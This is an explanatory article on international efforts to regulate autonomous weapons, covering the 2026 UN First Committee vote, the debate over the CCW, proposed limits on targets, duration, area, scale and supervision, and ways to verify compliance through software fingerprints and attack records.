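In October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. According to Anews, the Red Cross said that 163 of the UN's 193 members had backed the call. That is far more than the roughly 100 states that supported binding rules in Geneva. One reason for the gap is that more than 60 UN members don't belong to the CCW. Another may be that "an instrument" could be a political declaration, so a government can vote for the resolution without wanting a treaty. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December, but its vote would not be binding either.

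The vote matters more as a sign that a majority could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could also use the General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and the Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days later.

Supporters of this route point out that the CCW has produced little. It last banned a new type of weapon in 1995, though it also adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003. Antena 3's summary omits that protocol when it says that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Supporters also hope that a treaty among willing states would put pressure on the others, as the mine ban did to some extent.

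Russia says moving the talks out of the CCW would be counterproductive, and Britain calls the CCW "uniquely suited" to the task. Their position has merit, because a treaty that the main producers never join would leave most of the weapons unregulated. Russia has not joined the Arms Trade Treaty or the mine ban. Al-Monitor (2026) noted that some European countries have recently left the mine ban because they feel threatened by Russia. This suggests that even willing states may give up a rule if they expect an invasion.

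Britain's argument is weakened by the fact that the CCW is unlikely to produce a strict protocol. A government that can veto the text has little reason to accept a rule that would disrupt its own plans. The realistic options may therefore be a weak instrument that includes Russia and the United States or a strict one that doesn't. A strict instrument could still affect exports and joint operations, because its members might refuse to buy or host weapons that violate it.

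### Five limits on use

In 2021 the Red Cross proposed conditions for the second tier of a treaty. They would limit the types of target for autonomous weapons, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which armed forces use them, and would require human supervision and a way to intervene in time. The Group's 2023 report also mentioned limits on types of target and on the duration and scope of operations.

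The Red Cross wants to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bridge or a lorry is normally civilian and becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying ordinary passengers again by the time of the strike. The limit suits the technology because a weapon's seeker can measure an object's shape or signals but can't detect who has been using it. It would also stop armed forces from using autonomous weapons against many targets they care about, such as an enemy's supply lorries.

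**Duration.** A time limit on an attack reduces the risk that the information behind it goes out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a search area at random, on average *r* per hour. The chance that none has entered after *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). With an average of one vehicle every two hours, the chance is 92 per cent after ten minutes, 37 per cent after two hours and 6 per cent after five and a half hours. A single limit for every battlefield would work badly, because vehicles enter an area beside a motorway far more often than one in an empty desert.

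Limiting the area a weapon may search limits what it can encounter, but the size of that area is a poor measure of the risk to civilians. A weapon searching 100 square kilometres of desert might encounter ten civilian vehicles, while a single square kilometre of a city could contain 500. A useful rule would therefore limit the search to an area about which the commander has good, current information. Software can enforce the boundary unless jamming causes the weapon to miscalculate its position.

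A limit on the number of attacks gives people a chance to discover a mistake before the weapon repeats it, though it doesn't make any single attack more accurate. Suppose 20 munitions share a software fault that makes them identify ambulances as army vehicles. If someone has to check the results after every two attacks, the munitions might destroy two ambulances, but without a check they could destroy 20. The limit has to cover the whole group, because otherwise an army could launch 20 weapons that each make only one attack.

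To supervise a weapon and stop it if necessary, an operator needs a working data link, enough information to recognise a mistake and enough time to act on it. A rule requiring supervision must also cover what happens when the link fails. If the weapon must then break off its attack, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. If the rule requires supervision only "where feasible", a military that expects jamming can say that supervision was never feasible.

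The first four limits can partly make up for weak supervision. An operator has less to correct when a weapon makes one attack on a warship within five minutes, over a stretch of sea that someone has just surveyed. For similar reasons, Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded scheme allows less direct control in simpler surroundings.

### Applying the limits to four weapons

Suppose a treaty adopted all five limits in strict form. Autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military objectives by nature. The commander would need current information about the area throughout the search, someone would have to check the result of each attack before the next one, and a weapon that lost its link would have to break off. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it would use the Group's definition.

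| Weapon | Do the limits apply? | What would they permit? |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed bomber with missiles that search for warships | Yes, to the missiles; perhaps not if the crew has identified a particular formation | An attack on a warship in a recently surveyed area, as long as someone can still stop the missile |
| Drone that loses its link and flies home | No | The flight home, without an attack |
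| Drone that loses its link and follows a vehicle an operator marked | Probably not, if it can't choose another target | Completing the attack |
| Drone that loses its link and looks for another vehicle | Yes | No attack |
| Cruise missile sent to coordinates | No | A flight of any length, under existing law |
| Munition that searches for radars without a data link | Yes | No attack; with a link, a short search of a known area |
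| Munition that searches for people | Banned outright | Nothing |

Under these rules, missiles launched from a bomber have to meet the same conditions as missiles launched from a ship, so the bomber's crew has no special status. The crew might help by staying close enough to relay updates and orders to stop, but this would put them at some risk.

The strict rule on lost links would greatly limit attacks by Ukraine or any other country whose enemy jams heavily. A drone that lost its link could finish attacking a truck that an operator had marked, but could not switch to the next truck in the column. A negotiator might allow the switch if the operator had identified every vehicle in the column as military. That allowance would be close to the exception for a specific group of targets.

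The largest gap in these limits concerns weapons that fly to coordinates supplied by people, such as cruise missiles. A one-way drone can fly to its coordinates for five and a half hours without having to meet any of the limits, while a munition that searches an empty desert for ten minutes has to meet all of them. This difference makes sense if the only concern is a machine choosing the target, but less sense if the concern is outdated information, which can lead both weapons to kill civilians. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab would have complied with every limit, because people had supplied the coordinates. To cover such attacks, a treaty would need a separate duty to check the target again shortly before launch, and during long flights where a data link makes that possible.

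### Verification

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted physical objects, such as missile launchers, which take a long time to build and are hard to hide. A weapon's autonomous mode may be only software, which an army could install to let a drone choose its own targets and remove before inspectors arrived. A government can't escape the Group's definition by saying that it never intends to use the software, but inspectors would still have to find out that the software exists.

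Governments also have reasons to keep their software secret. Türkiye said that nothing in the Group's report should require states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. An enemy who learned how a seeker recognises tanks could build better decoys or disguise real tanks.

Even full access to a weapon's software might not be enough for inspectors to verify how it will behave. If engineers have trained a recognition program on examples, its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of instructions, so inspectors would have to test it. To be 95 per cent confident that it attacks the wrong object in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an error, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests, so a program that passed in dry summer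 weather might fail in snow.

A government could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its approved software with an international body, which would reveal less than depositing the software itself. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, and changing even one character changes the code. If investigators later obtained the software from a launcher or an unused weapon, they could check whether it was the approved version. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether that version was safe, or whether the weapon that exploded had carried it.

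Records of each attack may be more useful than inspections. They could include the software version, the search boundary, the target profile, what the sensors detected, what the operator saw and when each person acted. Investigators could use them to establish that a weapon left its permitted area, or that an operator approved a target after two seconds. They could also check whether people had selected the target before the weapon detected it.

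A record can't show how carefully someone thought. An operator could leave an image open for four minutes while answering messages. The record might also stop when jamming cuts the link, and the weapon's own memory usually won't survive the explosion. Engineers can make later changes to a record detectable by storing a fingerprint of each entry in the next one and regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider, but this doesn't prevent someone from entering false information.

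Such records would help with cases like Minab only if armed forces had to keep them for cruise missiles and bombs as well as autonomous weapons. A record of that strike could show how old the target data were, who approved the attack and whether anyone saw the warning an analyst had entered years earlier. The Pentagon may already hold much of this information, but a treaty could require governments to give attack records, with secret technical details removed, to independent investigators after serious civilian harm. Governments would probably resist sharing the records more than keeping them, because sharing would let outsiders judge their decisions.
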